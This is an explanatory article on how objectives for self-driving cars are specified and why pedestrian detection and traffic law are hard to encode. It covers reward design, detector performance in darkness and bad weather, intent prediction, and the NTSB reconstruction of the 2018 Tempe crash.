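# Why safe driving is hard to specify as an agent's objective: recognising pedestrians and encoding traffic law

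## What does it mean to give a self-driving car an objective?

In a self-driving car, software steers and brakes instead of a human driver, using cameras and other sensors. Some of these cars, called robotaxis, already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs a fleet that had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026.

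Engineers write down what counts as good driving, or collect examples of it, and let an algorithm find behaviour that fits, rather than writing out the right steering movement for every situation a self-driving car might meet. A specification states what the car should achieve and avoid, in a form a machine can evaluate. Any driver would include not hitting pedestrians and obeying the law. Both are hard to specify, because the first needs a machine that recognises people in every traffic condition, and the second needs traffic law in a form that a program can check.

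### One small reward and two drives

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, gets a number back for each, and changes so as to get larger numbers. The rule by which the driving software chooses its action from what it observes is its policy. The formula that produces the number at each step is the reward function, and the sum of those numbers over a whole drive is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, add up the return $G$ of a drive through $T$ successive states like this:

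$$G=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_{T-1},\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which the reward function $R$ computes from the state of the world $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. A policy's score is its average return over the drives it produces, and a policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher.

Take a reward with three terms, its weights invented for the example:

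$$r_t=\frac{\text{metres advanced}}{100}-50\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{person struck}]-5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{stop line crossed on red}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if not. Suppose two cars drive for one minute at 10 metres per second towards the same red light, and neither hits anybody. One car waits 20 seconds at the light, covers 400 metres, and gets a return of 4. The other runs the light and covers 600 metres. It earns 6 for progress but loses 5 for running the light, for a return of 1.

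If the light is red on half of all drives and green on the rest, a policy that waits at red averages 5 (6 on green, 4 on red), and a policy that never waits averages 3.5. Reducing the red-light penalty from 5 to 1 changes the averages to 5 and 5.5, so the optimal policy runs red lights, even though the car and the learning algorithm are the same. Knox and colleagues point out more generally that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises, and they found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they checked.

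The rewards that developers publish can be only slightly more complex than the toy example. In a 2026 tutorial, NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases driving models, recommends starting with a reward of four terms: progress with a weight of 1, minus 10 for any collision, minus 5 for leaving the road, and minus 0.01 times the distance from a reference path. It advises developers to add terms later for failures they find in simulation. The initial reward has no term for red lights, so crossing an empty junction on red carries no penalty of its own. This matters less than it might seem, because training starts from a model that has already learned from human drivers, who mostly stop, and the distance term weakly encourages the same behaviour.

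### Naming, defining and detecting

The conditions in the brackets are predicates, yes-or-no tests that a program has to evaluate. For "stop line crossed on red", the program must determine which of several signals governs the car's lane, where the line is, and whether the light was red when the bumper crossed it. An objective can go wrong because its designer left something out or defined a condition too loosely, or because the program evaluating the condition has wrong information about the scene.

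An optimiser gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out. Knox and colleagues list many candidates for inclusion: travel time, collisions, lawfulness, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the people who maintain the road. They add that all of these must be combined into one number, so each item must also be weighted against the others. The red-light penalty in the toy example was such a weight, and changing it reversed the result.

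A term in the objective can have the right name and still measure the wrong thing, depending on how it is defined. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the simplest collision term in the literature, a fixed penalty if there is a collision and zero otherwise. This gives the same penalty for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative in the review multiplies the penalty by one half plus the square of the speed. With speed in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 14 is then about 44 times the penalty at 2, which is better, though the formula still ignores who or what the car hit. Traffic rules also involve timing (stop first, then yield, then go), and researchers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, eventually or within a stated time.

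Detection can fail even when naming and definition are perfect. The true state is what is actually on the road, and the perceived state is what the car's sensors and software report. *OPTED* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning driving policies, makes this distinction in its notation, where the policy chooses actions from an observation $o_t=o(s_t)$ of the scene and never from the scene $s_t$ itself. If the car's software in the toy example reports the red light as green, the drive that runs the light earns 6 when scored by the perceived state, which beats waiting.

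So it matters a great deal whether the score uses the true state or the perceived one. During training, it commonly uses the true state or something close to it. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), the reward comes from two seconds of simulated driving based on the dataset's ground-truth annotations, which record where everything was, rather than on the car's camera images. *DriveZero* (2026) goes further by first training an action model to drive with privileged information from a simulator, then training a camera-based network to reproduce its trajectories. On a real street, the true state isn't available, so anything the car computes about its own safety or lawfulness is based on the perceived state.

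### From sensors to steering

The traditional design divides driving among a chain of modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb walking towards the road, or a red signal. Prediction estimates where each road user may be over the next few seconds. Planning then generates candidate paths for the car, assigns each a cost, and passes the one with the lowest cost to the controls. As Knox and colleagues note, a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so flipping the signs in the toy reward would turn it into a planner's cost function. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that the limitations they found in reward functions also apply to the objectives of modular systems.

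Planners can incorporate traffic rules in several ways. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe planners that treat a rule as a hard limit, such as a minimum following distance, and others that apply a penalty for breaking it. Other planners remove illegal manoeuvres from the options beforehand, so in a no-passing zone the car never considers changing lanes to overtake. All of these planners depend on the output of the perception system. If that output omits a pedestrian, the planner cannot steer around them, however large the penalty for a collision. The way perception errors carry over into planning is one reason researchers became interested in an alternative.

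That alternative is the end-to-end system, a single neural network that takes in camera images, a navigation command and the car's own motion, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Such a network need not contain a list of pedestrians or a variable that means "light red for my lane". Without these, the predicates of the toy reward would not refer to anything in the running car. During training, a simulator or a labelled dataset supplies their values.

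Waymo has moved most of the way from a modular design to an end-to-end one. In its early years it used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a shift to fewer, larger models, but rejects the pure end-to-end network as a black box whose failures are hard to explain. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since it competes with companies that rely on such networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model is trained as one piece but also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law,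 and can block it. Waymo's cars therefore evaluate something like legal predicates as they drive, but only on the perceived state.

### Where the objective sits

A planner's cost function runs in the car, which computes it for each candidate path. Engineers use a reward function to train a driving policy, and the car usually runs only the policy on the road. Nobody can read the penalty for running a red light from the policy's millions or billions of parameters.

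Much of today's training uses an objective that mentions neither pedestrians nor law. In imitation learning, developers record expert drivers and train the network to do what they did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the standard form:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is what the expert did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the policy's output and $y_i$. The formula accounts for pedestrian safety only to the extent that the recorded drivers avoided pedestrians. Much of the appeal of imitating an expert is that the designer doesn't have to name and define everything that matters.

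If the gap between the car's path and the expert's is measured only by distance, a path half a metre too far left scores the same as one half a metre too far right, even with a cyclist on the right. Yang and colleagues give the example of two paths equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking. They also describe how small errors compound. A car that drifts slightly from the lane centre ends up in situations that human drivers rarely face, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

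A benchmark score can become an objective too. NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving software, grades systems with a formula called the Predictive Driver Model Score, which combines collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Yang and colleagues report that researchers now also use this score directly as a training reward. The objective then omits anything the benchmark's designers left out of the score.

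### How developers train current systems

The developers' papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe training first by imitation, on a large amount of data, and then with a smaller stage of reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is unusually explicit about the driving objective. The training and evaluation data total 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The model first learns to predict the path that the human driver took, then learns to write a short explanation of each driving decision, and is finally trained with a reward. The reward has three parts. Another AI model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple rule gives 1 if the path matches the explanation and 0 if it does not. The third part scores the path, with penalties for squared distance from the expert's path, collision, and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration).

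Traffic law has no term of its own in that path score. It can still influence training indirectly, because human annotators discard clips of illegal driving, and a model scores better for mentioning a stop sign when the reference explanation mentions it too. The headline gains from the reinforcement stage are in two measures close to what the model was rewarded for. The quality of the explanations, as judged by an AI critic, improved by 45%, and the agreement between explanation and path improved by 37%.

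Much of this reward-based stage is still imitation. One term measures distance from the human's path, and the training formula penalises the model for straying far from its imitation-trained version. Imitation also dominates because reinforcement learning takes so much computation. NVIDIA's researchers call it prohibitive on the full dataset, so they use a selected subset. *OPTED* explains that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of trial steps, and that the simulator must render what the car's sensors would register at each step.

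Training is shifting somewhat away from matching recorded data. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes reinforcement fine-tuning in Alpamayo 1.5, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* reports it in the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super. The NVIDIA announcement also introduces software for closed-loop training, in which the car's actions change what happens next in the simulation. It acknowledges, however, that most training recipes in the field still match recorded data.

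Two Chinese carmakers report closed-loop reinforcement learning inside a world model, a network that generates the camera views that would follow each action. XPeng's *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that the training workflow has run from end to end and that internal road testers noticed better driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that, in simulation on 1,000 test scenes, a policy fine-tuned this way improved on safety and rule compliance while keeping competitive efficiency.

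Waymo describes two training loops. In the inner loop, its driving model practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, a separate model called the Critic flags poor driving by the real fleet, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. This second method seems closer to imitating a corrected example than to learning from reward. Waymo once relied mostly on human driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in that data.

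None of these accounts specifies how much of a system's final behaviour comes from reward and how much from imitation, and it is not obvious how to measure this. Waymo names what its Critic looks for, including safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, but publishes no reward terms or weights in either post. *X-World 1.6* cites a public research system whose reward covers safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane, but states that this does not describe the in-house training. Its engineers also withhold their quantitative road-test results. An outsider can look up the penalty for a collision in NVIDIA's tutorial, but cannot learn from these documents how heavily a Waymo robotaxi is penalised in training for running a red light, or whether the reward has a separate term for it.

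## Why is it hard to detect pedestrians in every traffic condition?

A planner can avoid only the pedestrians that the perception system detects. The system has to detect them many times a second, by day and night, whether they are adults, children or people half hidden behind a van. Detectors work best on people who are near, upright and well lit. Conditions that make them less accurate, such as darkness or fog, usually last for the whole encounter, so errors tend to occur in several consecutive frames.

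### From pixels to a list of people

A camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values. A detector is a neural network that turns this grid into boxes, each with a class (person, car, bus) and a score between 0 and 1. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, compute boxes and scores for the whole image in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and outputs a fixed number of candidate boxes at once. Lidar detectors work similarly, but their input is points in space instead of pixels.

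The raw output can contain hundreds of candidate boxes, most of them with tiny scores. Engineers therefore set a confidence threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it.

Testers grade a detector by comparing its remaining boxes with boxes that human annotators drew. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the annotator's box enough. Testers usually measure overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and require at least 0.5. For a person 40 pixels wide, a box can sit 13 pixels too far to one side and still pass, but an error of 4 pixels fails for a distant person 10 pixels wide.

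Suppose 50 test images contain 100 people, and the detector reports 90 boxes, of which 80 match a person. Its recall, the share of people it found, is 80%, and its miss rate is 20%. Its precision, the share of boxes that match a person, is 89%. The other 10 boxes are false alarms, or 0.2 per image. With a higher threshold, the detector might report 65 boxes, 62 of them correct. Precision then rises to 95% and false alarms fall to 0.06 per image, but the detector misses 38 people instead of 20.

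*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision, and that a miss leaves no trace while the car is running. False alarms are also a problem. *NHTSA*, an article in the truck drivers' magazine Land Line, describes drivers' complaints about automatic brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has been investigating 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete stop in a travel lane.

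Researchers usually summarise a detector in one number that doesn't depend on the threshold. Moving the threshold from high to low traces a curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$, and the area under that curve is the average precision:

$$AP=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Averaging this over classes gives the mean average precision (mAP), which is a reasonable way to compare two detectors. But a car runs at one threshold, and Taylor and colleagues object that mAP pools all thresholds and so doesn't show the miss rate at the one the car uses.

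### What each sensor loses

Cars can carry several kinds of sensor, and each has different weak spots.

| Sensor | Darkness | Rain | Fog | Glare | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | People beyond the headlights' reach | Sharpness, from drops on the lens and reflections on the road | Contrast | Detail near the sun or oncoming headlights | Pixels per person |
| Lidar | Nothing, since it supplies its own light | Some returns, plus stray points from drops | Range, because droplets scatter the pulses | Little, though direct sun adds noise | Points per person |
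| Radar | Nothing | Little | Little | Nothing | The ability to separate a person from objects nearby |
| Thermal camera | Nothing | Contrast, as wet clothing cools | Range in dense fog | Little | Pixels per person, of which it has fewer to begin with |

Fog reduces contrast at distance $d$ to roughly $e^{-\beta d}$ of its clear-air value, where $\beta$ grows with the density of the fog. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 metres makes $\beta$ about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 40 metres away then keeps about 30% of their contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so only about 9% of the light that would return in clear air reaches the sensor.

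Pedestrians are harder to detect at a distance, even in perfect weather. In a camera image 768 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 57 pixels high at 20 metres, 28 at 40 metres and 14 at 80 metres. A lidar that takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees, both vertically and horizontally, puts roughly 175 points on that person at 20 metres and 11 at 80. Detecting people at a distance matters because a car at 45 mph (20 metres per second) that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 39 metres to stop.

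Radar can help in darkness and fog. *Front crash prevention*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, explains that IIHS accepts daytime runs in place of its night tests for cars whose braking system uses only radar, because light levels do not affect them. But a person reflects radio waves weakly compared with a car, and road signs, drain covers and guardrails return echoes too. Thermal cameras pick out warm bodies on a cold night but lose them on a hot day, when the road is about as warm as the people on it.

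Combining sensors helps because they rarely all fail together, but the software still needs a rule for when they disagree. For example, a radar echo with no matching box in the camera image could be a pedestrian in black or a drain cover. Accepting a report from either sensor increases false alarms, while waiting for both to agree increases misses, which is a similar trade-off to the one in setting a threshold.

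### Trained in sunshine, tested at night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, a preprint from November 2026, Mahin, Das and colleagues measured how much performance camera detectors lose in conditions that their training did not include. They trained five detectors (three YOLO models of different sizes and versions, Faster R-CNN and DETR) on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of US driving footage. Without further training, they then tested the detectors on images from ACDC, a Swiss dataset, with 490 in fog, 496 in snow, 1,661 in rain and 487 at night.

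The table gives the fall in average precision compared with clear-day test images, as the range across the five detectors.

| Class | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9–13% | 1–11% | 21–27% | 35–49% |
| Car | 0–11% | under 1% | 6–15% | 22–34% |
| Truck | 0–12% | 24–40% | 2–39% | 73–91% |
| Bus | 0% | 45–66% | 51–68% | 77–88% |

People were somewhat harder to detect in fog and snow, harder still in rain, and hardest at night. The night results were far worse for buses and trucks than for people, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 829 people, so the bus and truck results are uncertain.

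Even on clear days, the detectors found only between 45% and 59% of the people in the images. At night they found between 25% and 39%. Many of these people were presumably small, distant or partly hidden, and posed no collision risk, so the figures do not mean that a car would fail to detect half the pedestrians in front of it.

What the detectors did report at night was about as trustworthy as before. The middle-sized YOLOv8 model's precision for people even rose, from 74% to 78%, while its recall fell from 54% to 32%. Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. For the three YOLO models this gap stayed at about 2 percentage points or less in every condition, and it was slightly smaller at night than on clear days. The explanation is in the formula, which averages over the boxes that a detector reports. A missed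 person has no box and so never enters the average. A car that watched for falling confidence as a sign of bad conditions would have had little warning from these models. (DETR, by contrast, was badly calibrated to start with and got worse, with an error of 44 points on clear days and 58 at night.)

The differences in the table may not be due to weather alone. Switching from BDD100K to ACDC changes the country, the cameras and the vehicles on the road as well as the weather. Bus detection was better in fog than on clear days, which fog is unlikely to have caused, and the scoring formula records any such gain as a loss of zero. A test on Swiss images taken in clear weather would have separated the effect of weather from that of the other changes.

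Taylor and colleagues partly checked this by comparing day and night within BDD100K. They took a YOLO detector trained on everyday photographs and set its threshold on clear-day images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects of all kinds. With the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36% at night. Detection therefore gets worse at night even within the same dataset. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the lost detections, but it produces many more false alarms.

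Training on different data would presumably help too. Mahin and colleagues left bad weather out of the training set to see how well the detectors generalise, whereas a company that plans to drive at night collects night images. So their results apply more to conditions that developers did not foresee, or could not collect enough data on, than to a robotaxi on an ordinary dark street.

### Night tests of ordinary cars

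Many ordinary cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver does not react to a person in the way. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), earlier IIHS research found that these systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made a negligible difference on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

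IIHS began testing pedestrian autobrake systems in the dark in 2022. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating in the first round, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. In the current nighttime test, an adult dummy either crosses the road while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph, or stands near the edge of the lane, facing away, while the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph. Testers run each scenario with low beams and with high beams, and award points for how much the car slows before impact.

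Carmakers have improved considerably since then. By March, 45 models had earned IIHS's highest award, which now requires a good rating in the pedestrian test (IIHS, 2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* reports that the Cybertruck, Tesla's Model 3, the F-150 Lightning and the Nissan Ariya all rated good, but only the two Teslas avoided the dummy in every run. Work vehicles lag behind. When IIHS tested cargo vans and heavy pickups in October 2026, two rated poor and four marginal for pedestrians, according to Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks*.

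A 2024 federal rule requires new cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them at up to 45 mph, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, and the industry had petitioned and sued against the rule, so the decision is not purely technical. NHTSA's findings are compatible with IIHS's more favourable ones, because IIHS tests at no more than 37 mph and gives credit for slowing down even if the car still hits the dummy.

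None of this applies directly to robotaxis, many of which carry more sensors and have no driver to fall back on. A braking test also shows only how the car behaves. If the car fails to slow, the tester cannot tell whether the system missed the dummy or detected it with too little confidence to trigger braking.

### Clothing, distance, hiding places and age

The 2025 IIHS study varied the dummy's clothes, which a standard test holds constant. Researchers drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark. They dressed it in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like a road worker's outfit. They also varied the street lighting.

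The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, at any level of lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The strips are meant to make people conspicuous, and human drivers quickly recognise their moving pattern as a person walking. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the strips probably confounded the sensors, though IIHS does not know why.

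More light did not always help either. With the dummy in white, the CR-V slowed by 95% on average under moderate lighting but by only 62% when the lighting was twice as strong. Yet the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in the standard night test of the time, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester's record is evidence that the problem can be solved. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports that the redesigned 2026 CX-5 now earns a good rating in the standard test, but that rating does not show how the car responds to reflective strips.

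Distant people are hard to detect because they cover few pixels and because training sets contain fewer people than cars. The BDD100K training images that Mahin and colleagues used contain about 140,000 labelled cars and 17,000 people. Even on clear days, their best detector had an average precision of 0.83 for cars and 0.64 for people.

Older benchmarks partly hid this problem. The Caltech Pedestrian benchmark, a standard test in the 2010s, ranked detectors mainly on how well they detected people who were at least 50 pixels tall and no more than about a third hidden. With the camera in the example above, the height threshold would exclude everyone more than about 23 metres away.

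Occlusion, when something blocks the view of a person, affects every sensor that needs a clear line of sight. In one IIHS test scenario, a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop, even if it brakes the instant the child appears. If the child appears closer than that, even a perfect detector can only reduce the speed of the impact. To avoid hitting the child, the car would have had to pass the parked vehicles more slowly. IIHS runs this scenario only in daylight, so its ratings do not measure how a car responds to a child in the dark.

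Children generally seem harder to detect than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images labelled by age, gender and skin tone. The detectors missed children markedly more often than adults, while the difference between people with darker and lighter skin was smaller. Height probably explains part of the gap between children and adults, since a shorter person covers fewer pixels. Even if a cost function attaches the same penalty to hitting any person, the car will protect children less if its detector misses them more often.

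Detectors also lose recall on a new dataset, even without a deliberate change of weather. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset, tuned its thresholds there, and tested it on another. As at night, the detector erred mostly by missing objects. It missed 58% of them, while only 13% of its reports were false.

### Ten misses in a row

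Failing to detect a pedestrian in a single frame rarely matters, because a car processes perhaps ten frames a second and tracking software can estimate the person's position across a short gap. Ten misses in a row are much more dangerous, since a car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% per frame. If each miss is an independent accident, like a roll of a die, the chance of missing the same person ten times running is

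$$0.05^{10}\approx 10^{-13}$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose that the detector works perfectly for 95% of the people it meets, and that for the other 5%, who are standing in the dark, it fails in every frame. Its recall per frame is still 95%. But the chance of ten misses in a row is now 5%, or 1 in 20.

Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. Let a fraction $h$ of encounters be hard, with a miss rate of $m_h$ per frame, and let the rest be easy, with a miss rate of $m_e$. If misses are independent within each group, then

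$$P(\text{ten misses})=h\,m_h^{10}+(1-h)\,m_e^{10}$$

Suppose 6% of encounters are hard, and the detector misses 80% of the frames in those and 0.2% in the rest. Overall recall is again 95%. The chance of ten straight misses is about 0.6%, or 1 in 155, which is still tens of billions of times higher than in the first calculation. Nearly all of that risk comes from the hard encounters, so improving the detector on the other 94% would raise overall recall but barely reduce the risk.

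The IIHS clothing study gives a real example close to the second calculation. When the dummy wore reflective strips, the CR-V and the CX-5 failed to slow on every run because the same cause was present each time. More frames or runs do not help against such an error, and a second sensor helps only if the same cause does not defeat it too.

Benchmark averages discard this information. They pool frames, so one person missed in ten consecutive frames counts the same as ten people missed once each. They also usually give a person on a distant pavement the same weight as a person 15 metres ahead in the car's lane. Averaging over classes can hide a loss in one class. For four of the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, the average over all four classes fell by at most 0.15% in fog, while average precision for people fell by between 9% and 13%.

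A more useful safety measure would be how often a car goes a full second without detecting somebody in its path, counted separately for darkness, rain, reflective clothing, children and so on. Showing that this rate is low takes a lot of data. By a standard rule of thumb, if a detector misses nobody in a test with $n$ people, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$. Even a detector that found all 829 people in the ACDC night images could still completely miss one person in 300.

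## What must the car know about a person besides where they are?

To choose a speed, the car must estimate where each person will be over the next few seconds. Even a detector that found every person in every frame would give the planner only a set of boxes, and someone waiting for a bus can have almost the same box as someone at the same spot on the kerb who is about to step out. Traffic law also often makes a driver's duty depend on what a person is doing or wants to do.

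### From boxes to predicted paths

Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames. In each frame it works out where every person it already knows about should now be, matches the new boxes to those positions, and updates each person's position and velocity. The linked record of one person is called a track. The simplest prediction extends the track in a straight line:

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau)=x(t)+v(t)\,\tau$$

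Here $x(t)$ is the person's position now, $v(t)$ is their velocity, and $\tau$ is how far ahead in time the software predicts. Someone 5 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second will reach it in about 3.6 seconds.

Estimating a person's velocity accurately requires positions measured over a long enough time. If each position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, a velocity calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. Over a full second, the same errors make the velocity wrong by at most 0.2 metres per second. So when a tracker loses a person and starts again, its first estimates are not accurate enough to show whether the person is moving.

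The software must also assign a class to each object it tracks. A woman pushing a bicycle may look like a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next. Combining evidence from many frames keeps one odd frame from changing the label. The label matters because prediction software often predicts that a cyclist will ride along a lane and a pedestrian will walk across it.

Straight-line prediction does not help predict whether someone standing at the kerb will cross, because their velocity is zero until they step out. Models that do this use cues such as posture, head direction and distance to the road. In 2019, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues released PIE, a set of videos filmed from a car in Toronto, and asked human viewers whether the people in them wanted to cross. Their model estimated this intention with 79% accuracy.

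Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2021), in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, tested whether models could predict from about half a second of video whether a person would start to cross one to two seconds later. The best model was right 87% of the time on PIE. On JAAD, another set of driving videos, it was right 85% of the time when the test included many people well away from the road, but only 58% when the test was limited to people who crossed or seemed about to. Later models have done better, but high accuracy can still come largely from easy cases.

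Even a fairly accurate predictor can give mostly false warnings when few people step out. Suppose 1,000 people stand near the kerb, 50 of them step out, and the predictor is right about 80% of each group. It gives a warning for 40 of the 50 who step out and for 190 of the 950 who stay. A car that braked at every warning would usually brake unnecessarily, and it would get no warning about the other 10 people who step out.

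People also respond to the car. Models of crossing behaviour often start from gap acceptance, in which a pedestrian compares the time until the next car arrives with the time needed to cross. Someone who would walk out in front of a car 7 seconds away will usually wait if it is 2 seconds away. By slowing down, the car can therefore cause the crossing it was trying to predict.

### Legal duties that depend on intention

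Several traffic codes define a driver's duties in terms that go beyond a person's position.

| Code | Wording or duty | What the car must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code 21950(a) | Yield to "a pedestrian crossing the roadway" | Whether the person is walking across the road or just standing in it |
| California Vehicle Code 21950(c) | Take care when approaching a person "within any marked or unmarked crosswalk" | Where a crosswalk lies, even if the road has no paint |
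| German road traffic regulations, section 26 | Let people cross who "erkennbar benutzen wollen" (recognisably want to use) a pedestrian crossing | What the person wants, and whether it shows |
| British Highway Code, rule H2 | When turning at a junction, give way to people "crossing or waiting to cross" | Why the person is standing there |
| German road traffic regulations, section 3 | Slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help | Age and frailty |

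At a zebra crossing, the Highway Code advises drivers to give way to people who are waiting to cross and requires them to give way to anyone who has moved onto the crossing. A car that obeyed only the requirement could ignore everyone on the pavement, but to follow the advice as well, it has to tell people who are waiting to cross from people who are chatting next to the crossing.

The German wording limits the duty to wishes that a driver can recognise. This is reasonable for human drivers, who all have roughly the same ability to read a pedestrian's behaviour. For a machine, it is unclear whose ability counts. A car shouldn't have fewer duties because its software recognises fewer intentions than a person would.

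### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber, the ride-hailing company, which was developing its own driving software and testing it with a human safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's output. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

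| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
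| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so after most changes it treated Herzberg as stationary again. When she kept one class long enough for the software to predict movement, the goal for that class led it to predict that she would move along the road instead of across it.

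The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB its design did not consider people who cross away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB explains that the software assigned no goal to such pedestrians but could still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross, if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. So the missing goal might not have mattered much if the software had classified her correctly and kept that classification.

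The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction as late as 2.5 seconds before impact, with about 48 metres left, would have been just early enough.

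Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when preventing a collision would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, it sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow maximum braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

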